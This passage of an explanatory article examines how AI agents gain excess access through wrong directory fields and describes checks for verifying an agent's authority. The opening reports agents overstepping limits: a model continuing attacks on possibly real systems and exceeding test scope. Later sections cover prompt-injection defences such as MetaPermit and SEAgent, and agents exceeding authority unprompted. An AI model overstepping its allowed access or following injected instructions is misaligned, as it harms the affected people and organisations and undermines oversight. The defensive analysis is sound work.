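Claude had also received a false description of its situation, so it may have believed that the systems were not real. To test this, Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 continued attacking them, even though it recognised that real harm was now more likely. However, the models in the incidents kept to their assigned exercise and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

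A similar but less serious pattern appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which mentions that models used faulty settings in the company's test environments without compromising any outside system.

An agent can also overstep when its access was granted deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and affected real people and organisations. The model's usual cyber safeguards were switched off and it was trying to break into a simulated network, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent that drafts letters would overstep.

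### Attributes that a language model supplies

A department field can't show whether opening a particular file serves the user's current request. Some systems therefore get a language model to supply attributes about the request itself. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model answer five questions each time an agent proposes to use a tool:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
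| Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all |
| Does the request justify the details of the call? | Yes, no |

MetaPermit then applies fixed rules to the answers to reach a decision, and it refuses any combination of answers that no rule covers. In Ma and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but the agent receives a note from an attacker, Eve, with instructions to pay her instead. Sending money serves Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies Eve as the recipient, so MetaPermit refuses the transfer and explains why. The agent can then pay Bob.

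In 7,545 simulated attacks on agents using Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the success rate from 26.5 per cent to zero. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 2.9 to 0.08 per cent, or six cases. In all six, the model had only repeated the attacker's text while rejecting it. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, 1.5 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

The protection also stopped useful work. With Qwen3-235B, agents completed 50 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 62 per cent without MetaPermit. The loss was much greater on open-ended tasks. In one set of tasks about everyday life, completion fell from 61 to 15 per cent.

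These results measure what the whole system did, not how often the model answered each question correctly. To test consistency separately, Ma and colleagues submitted the same 50 requests 20 times each. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6 per cent of requests. MetaPermit's final decision stayed the same for 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when the same model decided directly whether to allow the action. On average, 90 per cent of MetaPermit's decisions on a request matched its most common decision for that request.

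An attribute inferred by a model can therefore go wrong differently from a directory field. If the claims agent's department is wrong in the directory, it stays wrong until somebody corrects it, and an auditor can reproduce the result. A model's answer can't become outdated like this, because the model produces a new one for each request. But the answer may be wrong once and right when an auditor repeats the test, so the system has to keep the original answers.

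Surapani and colleagues object that if a system can't reliably obtain attributes such as purpose or sensitivity, its decision may depend on attributes "produced by the very model it governs". The objection applies to these experiments because Ma and colleagues used the same model to run the agent and to answer the five questions.

Ma and colleagues describe MetaPermit's guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic". The same answers about an action always lead to the same decision, but the rules can't check whether those answers are true. The model can't change the rules, a bad action gets through only if the answers form a permitted combination, and an auditor can see which answer was wrong. Ma and colleagues tested this with 95 malicious actions, accompanied by text meant to influence the answers. The text made the risk answer more favourable in 17 per cent of cases, but the rules still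 blocked every action.

This reply limits the effect of a wrong answer but doesn't make the answer more reliable. The evidence for it is also stronger for attacks than for drift. If the same model both acts and answers the questions, an agent that searches a manager's mailbox because it thinks this is helpful may also classify the search as supporting the user's goal. The tests with malicious actions don't show whether that happens.

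*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that labels tools in advance instead of asking the governed model for attributes while it works. The labels cover what a tool acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, and whether the tool's output is private or trustworthy. SEAgent labels agents only by whether they come from a verified source. In the experiments, a language model proposed the tool labels and people corrected them.

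Ji and colleagues compared the model's labels with people's for 80 tools, using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The kappa for agreement between the model and the people was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, where 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.77 means that they disagreed about roughly 11 of the 80 tools.

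People rated a tool for opening web pages as moderately sensitive because it could help with phishing, but the model rated its sensitivity as low. Several of SEAgent's rules block only tools above low sensitivity, and SEAgent allows anything that no rule blocks. Those rules would therefore fail open if a tool were wrongly rated low, like the insurer's rule "employeeType ≠ Agent".

With corrected labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two sets of tests, including one in which 39 per cent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. It raised no false alarms in tasks that needed one or two tools, and had a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent in tasks that needed more. The two false alarms occurred because SEAgent treated Wikipedia as an untrusted source. These tests don't show how many attacks would succeed with the model's uncorrected labels.

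Ji and colleagues argue that fixed labels make decisions predictable and easy to audit, although the labels can't adapt while the agent is running. Cao and colleagues found that trusted agents can exceed their authority without an attacker prompting them, contrary to an assumption in Ji and colleagues' design. SEAgent's published rules mostly cover cases where untrusted material leads to a sensitive action, so they would probably let an agent read a manager's mailbox on its own initiative.

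### Whether attribute errors are the cause

The evidence differs a great deal between the three claims:

| Claim | What supports it | What is still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Agents receive excess permissions | Fernando showed that Microsoft's standard rule for members matches an agent's account, and Anthropic reported mistaken internet access | The share of working agents affected |
| Agents use excess permissions | Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested it, and Anthropic reported real cases | How often it happens in ordinary work |
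| Attribute errors are the cause | Fernando's test showed that a field can decide whether an agent matches a rule | How often a wrong field leads an agent to an unapproved action |

No published experiment seems to have traced a wrong attribute through to an agent's action. The Kiro outage can't serve as an example, because Amazon never explained why the engineer's role was too broad. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two copies of an agent the same model, instructions and tasks, incorrectly recording one copy's department as Payments, and counting how often each opens the ledger.

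The cause of the excess access might affect what the agent does. If the claims agent can read its own record and finds "Payments" there, it has a reason to think that the ledger is part of its job. The error would then both grant the access and remove a reason not to use it, making $P(U \mid W, E)$ higher than $P(U \mid E)$. Clear instructions that the agent works only on claims could have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have tested either effect.

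### Comparison with human staff

The experiments don't show that an agent is more likely than a person to use access granted by mistake. Cao and colleagues' main results have no human baseline, and an employee who had to write a follow-up email might well search the customer's history too. The evidence about people is mixed. The IRS found no sign that the 23 former employees had used the network after leaving, while unauthorised users at Homeland Security opened intelligence products 1,525 times. Neither case shows how many people noticed that they had too much access and chose not to use it.

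The argument about volume is stronger, because it holds even if agents behave no worse than people. If an employee writes 20 letters a day and opens the ledger for 10 per cent of them, the employee opens it twice a day. An agent that writes 2,000 letters and opens the ledger for only 1 per cent of them opens it 20 times a day, even though it is ten times less likely to do so for any given letter.

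If the directory wrongly lists an employee under Payments, the employee still knows that they work in Claims and might report the mistake. An agent has only the information from its training, instructions and available records. Several agents that share a model and instructions may also all make the same mistake.

Because of that similarity, the insurer can test in advance what its agent would do with an open ledger, which it can't do for each employee. It can run the same tasks hundreds of times in a test environment with a fake ledger.

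## How to verify an agent's authority

Watching how an agent behaves with a fake ledger doesn't tell the insurer whether the real ledger is open to it, or which mistakes would open it. To find out, the insurer has to check the records, the rules and the grants together, which it can do in eight steps:

| Step | Errors it catches | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended reach and name an owner | Access that nobody approved, even if the record is correct | A manager's time, and again whenever the agent's job changes | Judgement |
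| 2. List every rule the agent's accounts can match and what each group grants | Old rules that cover new accounts | A long search in a large directory | Product test of the problem, judgement for the remedy |
| 3. Exclude agents from broad rules and review negative conditions | Old rules, misspelled values and blanks | Little work, but a slip can empty a group | Product test, except for blanks |
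| 4. Change each field once and record the permissions gained | Wrong and blank values, before they occur | A test account and a script | Product test of the tool, judgement for the method |
| 5. Compare access before and after each bulk import, and hold large changes | Errors and new meanings that affect many records | Delays and false alarms | Judgement |
| 6. Record who may edit each field, its source and its age | Outdated values, and fields the agent can influence | Permanent record-keeping | Judgement |
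| 7. Set an authority ceiling and recheck before consequential actions | Access above the ceiling, and permissions that somebody has withdrawn | Slower actions, and stopped work when a check fails | Proof, if its assumptions hold, and some experiments |
| 8. Rehearse pausing and resuming the rules | None, but it limits the spread of an error | Staff time and a test environment | Judgement |

"Product test" means somebody tried it on the actual software, and "judgement" means the reasoning seems sound but nobody has measured the effect. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole.

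### The intended reach and the rules that affect it

The insurer should list the access the agent is meant to have before anyone looks up its current permissions. Otherwise, the list may just copy the directory. A useful entry names the resources, the operations, an end date and the person responsible. For the claims agent, it might be "read claims files and draft letters until 30 June; owner: the claims manager".

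How the agent does its job affects what belongs on the list. Suppose each letter has to give the date of the last payment. The agent could look it up in the ledger, or the payments team could copy the date into the claims file. If both produce good letters, the ledger doesn't belong in the intended reach. Zhou and Zhang make this argument in general terms. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that a plan $\pi$ needs and $G$ is what the agent already has, they recommend looking first for an adequate plan with

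$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

and asking for more only if there isn't one. An exact calculation of the permissions that one plan needs can still give an agent too much, because a different plan might need less.

Next, the insurer lists the rules that the agent user account can match. It adds the permissions that the agent identity holds directly or inherits from its blueprint, and the groups of any person whose rights the agent borrows. It must then find out what each group grants. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* includes two easily overlooked entries in its checklist. A group can assign software licences, so an agent that joins it may use up the last one and leave a new employee without the product. A group can also determine which Conditional Access policies apply, so joining it might change the agent's sign-in conditions.

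### Agent conditions and blank fields

Fernando's blueprint condition keeps agents out of a broad rule regardless of their department or job title, so the insurer should add it to every such rule unless it wants agents in the group. Fernando advises checking the new rule on real accounts before saving it, and counting the group's members afterwards. These checks can catch a rule that matches nobody, which would otherwise go unnoticed until somebody loses access.

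Negative conditions need a separate review because they are easy to get wrong even without agents. In *Dynamic Group*, a question on Microsoft's community forum, an administrator wanted a group of all employees except those in certain departments. The rule required that the department not start with "Convention" *or* not start with another excluded name, and it let in about 2,900 accounts. The administrator needed to join the conditions with "and". With "or", they exclude nobody, because no department name can start with both words, so every name meets at least one condition.

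It is harder to tell from reading how a rule treats blank fields. Microsoft explains in the rule manual how to test whether a field is null, but doesn't seem to explain what `-ne "Agent"` returns when the field is blank. One example in the manual, `user.employeeId -ne "null"`, could mislead people, because Microsoft also explains there that quotation marks turn null into ordinary text. An administrator who copies the example to select people with an employee ID would be testing whether the ID differs from the word "null". If Entra counts a blank as different, the rule also admits everyone without an ID.

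Older advice may be out of date. *Null Dynamic Membership Rules in Azure Active Directory* (2018) describes a failed attempt to get a "not null" rule to work, but the manual now gives `-ne null` as the correct form.

The insurer could settle the question with a single test on an account with a blank field, but it is safer to write rules that don't depend on the answer. Entra's rules don't support employeeType, so suppose the insurer has copied it into extensionAttribute1, one of the directory's spare fields. It could write the rule for the identity documents in several ways:

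| Rule for the identity documents | Agent with a blank field | Agent marked "AI Agent" |
|---|---|---|
| `user.extensionAttribute1 -ne "Agent"` | Undocumented | Gets in |
| `(user.extensionAttribute1 -ne null) -and (user.extensionAttribute1 -ne "Agent")` | Stays out | Gets in |
| `user.extensionAttribute1 -in ["Employee","Contractor"]` | Should stay out | Stays out |
| The first rule, with `-and (user.agentIdentityBlueprintId -eq null)` added | Stays out | Stays out |

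The third version also excludes any employee whose field is blank, so the insurer should fill in the blanks before using it. Entra ignores case when it compares text, so an account marked "agent" still counts as "Agent".

### Changing one field at a time

Even well-written rules can combine in ways that nobody expected. The insurer can look for this by changing one field of the agent's record, working out the agent's new reach, restoring the field and moving on to the next. If $a$ is the current record and $a[f \to v]$ is the same record with field $f$ set to $v$, the permissions gained are

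$$\text{Gain}(f,v) = R(a[f \to v]) \setminus R(a)$$

where $R$ gives the reach that follows from a record and the backslash removes whatever the agent could already reach. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, describe this kind of review as a "before the fact audit", in which an administrator sees the consequences of assigning a value before assigning it.

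With the insurer's original four rules, the claims agent gives these results:

| Field | New value | Permissions gained | Permissions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| department | Payments | Payment ledger | Claims files |
| department | Clams | None | Claims files |
| department | Blank | None | Claims files |
| employeeType | AI Agent | Customer identity documents | None |
| employeeType | Blank | Customer identity documents, if the engine counts null as "not equal" | None |
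| userType | Guest | None | Staff intranet |

The changes to employeeType deserve attention first because they only add access, so people are unlikely to complain about them. The insurer can fix the rule that uses employeeType straight away. Access to the ledger is harder to fix, because a rule for the payments department is supposed to admit accounts in Payments. The insurer could exclude agents from the ledger, or accept the risk and control who can edit an account's department.

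The number of tests grows slowly if each test changes only one field. With 20 departments, two user types and five employee types, there are 24 ways to change one field to another valid value. Adding a blank and a misspelling for each field brings the total to 30. Testing every combination of valid values would take 200 tests.

Testing one change at a time can miss access that requires two errors. Suppose a rule requires the department to be Payments and the employeeType to be anything except "Agent". Changing either field alone doesn't give the claims agent access, but changing both does. Testing every pair of changes would add 207 tests, which is reasonable for a script. Two errors are less likely than one, unless the same faulty import causes both.

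In Entra, the interface that Fernando used evaluates a rule against an existing account, so the insurer needs a spare agent user account whose fields it can change, rather than a made-up record. The account will actually join groups during the test, so no working agent should use it. It should stay enabled, because some rules admit only enabled accounts and testing them with a disabled one would give misleading results.

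Administrators can also check a rule in Entra's web portal. According to Microsoft, the portal tests up to 20 accounts at a time and shows the result of each condition. A network fault or an invalid rule produces "Unknown", which doesn't mean "no". The portal is adequate for a few important groups, but testing 30 versions of the record against 400 groups would take 12,000 evaluations, so the insurer would want a script.

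The insurer also has to run the test again after any new rule or any new permission on an existing group, because either can change what a field does.

### How many errors to expect

A rough calculation can help the insurer decide how much of this work is worthwhile. Suppose it has 200 agents with four fields each, 2 per cent of the fields are wrong, and a quarter of the errors cause an agent to match a rule it shouldn't. The expected number of unintended memberships is

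$$200 \times 4 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 4$$

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the last two for agents. If 10 per cent of the fields were wrong, as in the IRS's list of active contractors, the answer would be 20.

The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If each field went wrong independently, the insurer would have about a 2 per cent chance of having no unintended memberships and a less than 1 per cent chance of having ten or more. Checking a few suspicious accounts each month would then seem sufficient.

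Renaming a department breaks the independence assumption. Suppose 100 of the agents are in Claims, and a rule lets every account outside Claims read complaints about how claims staff behaved. The insurer renames the department "Claims and Recovery", and the next synchronisation updates all 100 records. All 100 agents now satisfy "department ≠ Claims" and can read the complaints. They also lose access to the claims files, because they no longer satisfy "department = Claims".

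Suppose individual fields are never wrong, but there is a 4 per cent chance that a recent rename has put 100 agents in the wrong group. The expected number of unintended memberships is again $0.04 \times 100 = 4$, but the insurer usually has none and occasionally has 100 at once.

Spot checks are much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If four of the 200 agents have unintended access, a random sample of 20 has only about a 35 per cent chance of including any of them. If 100 agents have it, the sample will almost certainly include several. The insurer can therefore find the effects of a rename by checking a few agents after each import, but it needs to check every agent to find isolated errors.

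### Comparing access around a bulk import

Before a bulk import, the insurer should save a list of each agent's groups and permissions. It can then apply the import to a copy of the records, calculate the new memberships and see what would change. Waiting until the import has finished is risky because Entra starts updating groups when the records change.

Several products can stop an unusual import, but most check for lost access or deleted accounts. Okta's *Import safeguards* describes a limit on the share of users who can lose access to applications in one import, and its *Enable or disable import safeguards* gives the default as 20 per cent. Microsoft's tool for copying accounts from an organisation's own servers stops by default if it would delete more than 500 objects. Microsoft notes that renaming one organisational unit, a folder of accounts, can put everything in it outside what the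 tool synchronises. An insurer with 200 agents could lose all of them this way without reaching the limit.

None of these limits counts newly granted access. If an import wrongly changes the department on 100 records to Payments, it deletes no accounts, so Microsoft's deletion limit doesn't apply. Microsoft's *Accidental delete prevention* explains that a similar setting for groups only prevents deletion of the group itself.

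*Thresholds for imports and provisioning*, from the identity-management company Omada, describes a broader check. Omada's software calculates the percentage of objects that an import would create, change or delete, and suspends the import if any percentage reaches a set maximum. The person responsible for the source system then decides whether to continue. According to Omada, the software skips this calculation when it has no earlier data, so the first import of agents from a new system would go through without this check.

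A percentage limit also can't catch a mistake that affects only one account. If the claims agent is one of 3,000 accounts and only its department changes, the import affects 0.03 per cent of them. The insurer therefore needs a separate rule to hold any change that would take an agent outside its intended reach, even if it affects only one agent. It can keep the percentage limit for errors that affect many people at once.

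Pausing an import to prevent accidental removals can also prolong access that should end. An Okta customer posting as 9up76 was closing the accounts of 140 people who were leaving. Okta calculated that the import would remove 120 of 173 application assignments, or 69.4 per cent, and paused all the customer's imports. The departures were genuine, and the customer suspected that the pause was keeping some accounts open.

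Another customer, User15874270057153105080, found the safeguards helpful but couldn't see which people an import would have affected. An alert might report that 80 of 3,290 assignments were at risk without naming any accounts. Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* tells administrators to resume the imports if they expected the changes and to cancel the affected import if they didn't. Without a list of names, administrators are largely guessing whether the changes are the ones they expected. The insurer's own alert should show the old value, the new value and the permissions gained for each agent.

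### The source, age and editors of each field

A comparison shows that a department has changed, but not whether the new value is right. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know where the value came from. Hu and colleagues' guide, which NIST published as Special Publication 800-205, offers five criteria for judging attributes. Applied to the claims agent's department, they lead to questions like these:

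| Criterion | What it covers | Question about the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Which fields and values exist, and who governs them | Does "Claims" have one agreed meaning? |
| Veracity | Whether values are correct and come from a trustworthy source | Who confirmed that the agent works in Claims? |
| Security | Protection of values in storage and in transit | Who can edit the field, and can the agent? |
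| Readiness | How often systems refresh values, and what happens if the source is unavailable | How soon does a correction reach the claims application? |
| Management | Descriptions of the values, reviews and logs | Who made the last change, and who approved it? |

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a record for Joe Smith. The record shows that he supplied the information himself, that it came from the US government's jobs website, and when it was last updated. Such a value might be good enough for public information but not for a sensitive system. They also point out that trusting a source is different from agreeing with it. The insurer may be certain that "Payments" came from the personnel database, but the value may still be wrong.

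Their example records when a value was last updated, but for agents the insurer should also record when a person last confirmed it. After an agent moves from Claims to Complaints, a nightly job can copy the old value, "Claims", 100 times, and each copy makes it look current.

The list of editors has to include all the people and software that can change the directory or its source. If another agent tidies the staff records, anyone who can give that agent instructions can in effect edit them too.

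The guide has limits as a standard for agents. Hu and colleagues wrote it mainly for organisations that share attributes with one another, and they exempt software from parts of their discussion of veracity. That exemption doesn't suit an agent's user account, because a clerk may have typed in its department, as with a person's account. Their sample scheme for rating attributes also requires only that values be refreshed often enough to meet the system's performance requirements. A nightly refresh might meet that standard, but an agent can do a lot between refreshes.

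For stricter security, Hu and colleagues suggest logging every change and possibly recertifying the checks on attributes once a year. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) argues that permissions drift from what people intended through ordinary operation, for instance when teams change or somebody updates an agent without reviewing its access. Because a year is a long time for an agent, the insurer would do better to review the record whenever the agent gets a new job, owner, tool or model, and to use the yearly review to catch anything else.

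### Ceilings and checks before consequential actions

Any of the steps so far can fail, so the insurer also needs a fixed limit on what the claims agent can do, whatever groups it belongs to. It could enforce the limit in a gateway that the agent can't change or bypass.

Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential doesn't show that an action is still authorised, even when the action is below the ceiling. Another agent may have used up a shared limit, or an earlier attempt may already have succeeded.

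Suppose the insurer allows one settlement offer per claim and has two agents working on the same claim. Both check, find that nobody has made an offer, and each sends one. To prevent this, the system has to check the limit and reserve the offer in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. If the mail system then fails to respond, the agent doesn't know whether the letter went out, so the reservation should stay in place until somebody confirms whether it did. Ordinary software can retry safely by attaching the same identifier to each attempt. An agent might instead rewrite the letter or choose another tool, and the second attempt would be treated as a new letter.

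Relying on access tokens to expire works badly for fast agents. An agent that performs $v$ operations a second with a token lasting $T$ seconds can perform up to $v \times T$ operations after somebody withdraws its permission. At five operations a second with a one-hour token, that is 18,000 operations. If the agent has to recheck its permission after every 100 operations, it can perform at most 100 after the withdrawal. Tallam cites work by Parakhin in which counting operations instead of time reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

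Checking the latest records before every operation would be slow, and the agent would stop whenever the directory was unavailable. The insurer can reserve that check for actions it can't undo, such as sending a letter, paying money or passing data to another company. A recent copy of the permissions may be enough for saving a draft. Reading data is a difficult case, because nobody can take back what an agent has already read and passed on.

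### Pausing and resuming the rules

If a faulty import reaches the directory, an administrator can freeze each group's membership by pausing the rules that determine it, as Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Pause Membership Processing for Dynamic Group Membership* (2022) explains. This helps only if the administrator acts before Entra processes the change. If the agent has already joined the ledger group, pausing keeps it there, so the insurer first has to remove the group's access to the ledger or stop the agent, and then correct the record.

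Microsoft provides scripts that pause all dynamic groups, only those on a list, or all except those on a list. Resuming takes longer because the administrator first restarts the critical groups and then, at least 12 hours after the pause, restarts the others in batches of up to 100. An insurer with 1,000 non-critical groups would need ten batches. Each group stays paused until it is restarted, so pausing everything because of one wrong department entry would probably do more harm than good.

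A rehearsal in a test environment can reveal practical problems. According to Microsoft, pausing a group requires at least the Groups Administrator role, so a group's owner may be unable to do it. Whoever is on call at night needs that role or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Microsoft's rate limits can also slow the scripts in a large directory.

The administrator should save each group's status and the date of its last membership change before pausing any groups. The script in Microsoft's *Pause all groups and administrative units with dynamic membership* skips groups that are already paused. Afterwards, those groups look the same as the ones it paused, so an administrator could restart them by mistake. Pausing and restarting a group also replaces the date of its last change with a placeholder until Entra has processed the group again.

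Administrators can also pause membership processing during a planned change. Office 365 IT Pros' *Reasons to Pause Membership Processing for Entra ID Dynamic Groups* (2023) suggests this for restructurings, mergers and office moves, when many records change over several days. For the renamed claims department, the insurer could pause the affected groups, update the records and the rules, test both on sample accounts and then resume. Otherwise, Entra might process the new department name with the old rules and give 100 agents the wrong access until somebody updated the rules.

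### False alarms and review fatigue

People stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless. Suppose the insurer's agents gain or lose permissions for good reasons ten times a week, and by mistake four times a year. A reviewer who sees every change will see 524 a year, fewer than 1 per cent of them mistakes. After a few months of approving everything, the reviewer may well approve mistaken access to the ledger too.

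Comparing each change with the intended reach would remove most of these alerts, since an already approved change needs no second review. But the alerts will return if nobody keeps the intended reach up to date. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clear request, and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. That saves effort, but the experiments on coding agents showed how risky broad approvals can be when they outlast their task.

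Checks on individual actions can create even more work. Tallam cites a delegation protocol by Chen under which agents carried out 79.5 per cent of actions on their own, referred 6.1 per cent to a person and had 14.4 per cent blocked. If the claims agent drafted 2,000 letters a day and the same rates applied, staff would have to review 122 letters and another 288 would be blocked. Staff with that workload are likely to ask for a higher ceiling, and they may be right if most of the blocked letters were legitimate. The insurer should therefore record how many actions it refuses and how many of those refusals turn out to be mistakes.

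### Dynamic or assigned groups for agents

The insurer could avoid many of these problems by putting agents only in assigned groups, not dynamic ones. A typing mistake in the department field would then not change an agent's groups. Each membership would also come from a decision made independently of the record, so the insurer could compare the two.

The argument for dynamic groups is that people forget to remove access. When the claims agent moves to Complaints, one correction to its record can remove it from every group that depends on its department. With assigned groups, somebody has to find each group and remove the agent by hand. Ben's leftover access to the ledger came from this kind of omission, and audits keep finding similar cases.

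But dynamic groups remove old access only if somebody updates the record. Suppose the agent belongs to 12 groups that it should leave, and that people forget any given task 5 per cent of the time. With assigned groups there are 12 separate removals, so there is a 46 per cent chance that somebody forgets at least one. With dynamic groups there is only one task, but if somebody forgets it, the agent keeps all 12 memberships. The average number of leftover memberships is 0.6 in both cases:

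$$12 \times 0.05 = 0.05 \times 12 = 0.6$$

Assigned groups often leave small amounts of outdated access in place, while dynamic groups rarely leave any but can leave a lot when they do. Dynamic groups work better if people update records more reliably than they update groups. That is plausible for employees, because payroll and managers depend on their records. An agent has no salary, so its record can list the wrong department for months without anyone noticing.

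A manager can review a list of five agents, but not thousands that software creates and deletes every day. For those, the insurer could use a dynamic group with a rule that selects all agents with a particular blueprint. This rule doesn't depend on anything a clerk types. But the blueprint shows only an agent's type, so this works only if all agents of that type should have the same access.

Some products let administrators combine the two approaches. In Active Roles, a directory management tool, an administrator can exclude a particular account from a dynamic group. According to Quest, the exclusion overrides every rule that would include the account. The insurer could use an exclusion to keep the claims agent out of the ledger group even if the agent's department changed to Payments.

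A dynamic group that is converted to an assigned group keeps all the members that its rule had admitted, according to One Identity's *Active Roles 8.1.4*. These would include any agent that joined by mistake, so the insurer should check every member before converting a group.

For most organisations with a modest number of agents, assigned groups are probably the better choice for anything as sensitive as the ledger or the identity documents, provided that each membership has an owner and an end date. The end date removes access even if everybody forgets to. If the agent still needs access, its work stops on that date until somebody approves its access again, so the owner should get a reminder beforehand. Dynamic groups are reasonable for low-risk access that many agents need, such as access to a shared calendar of public holidays.
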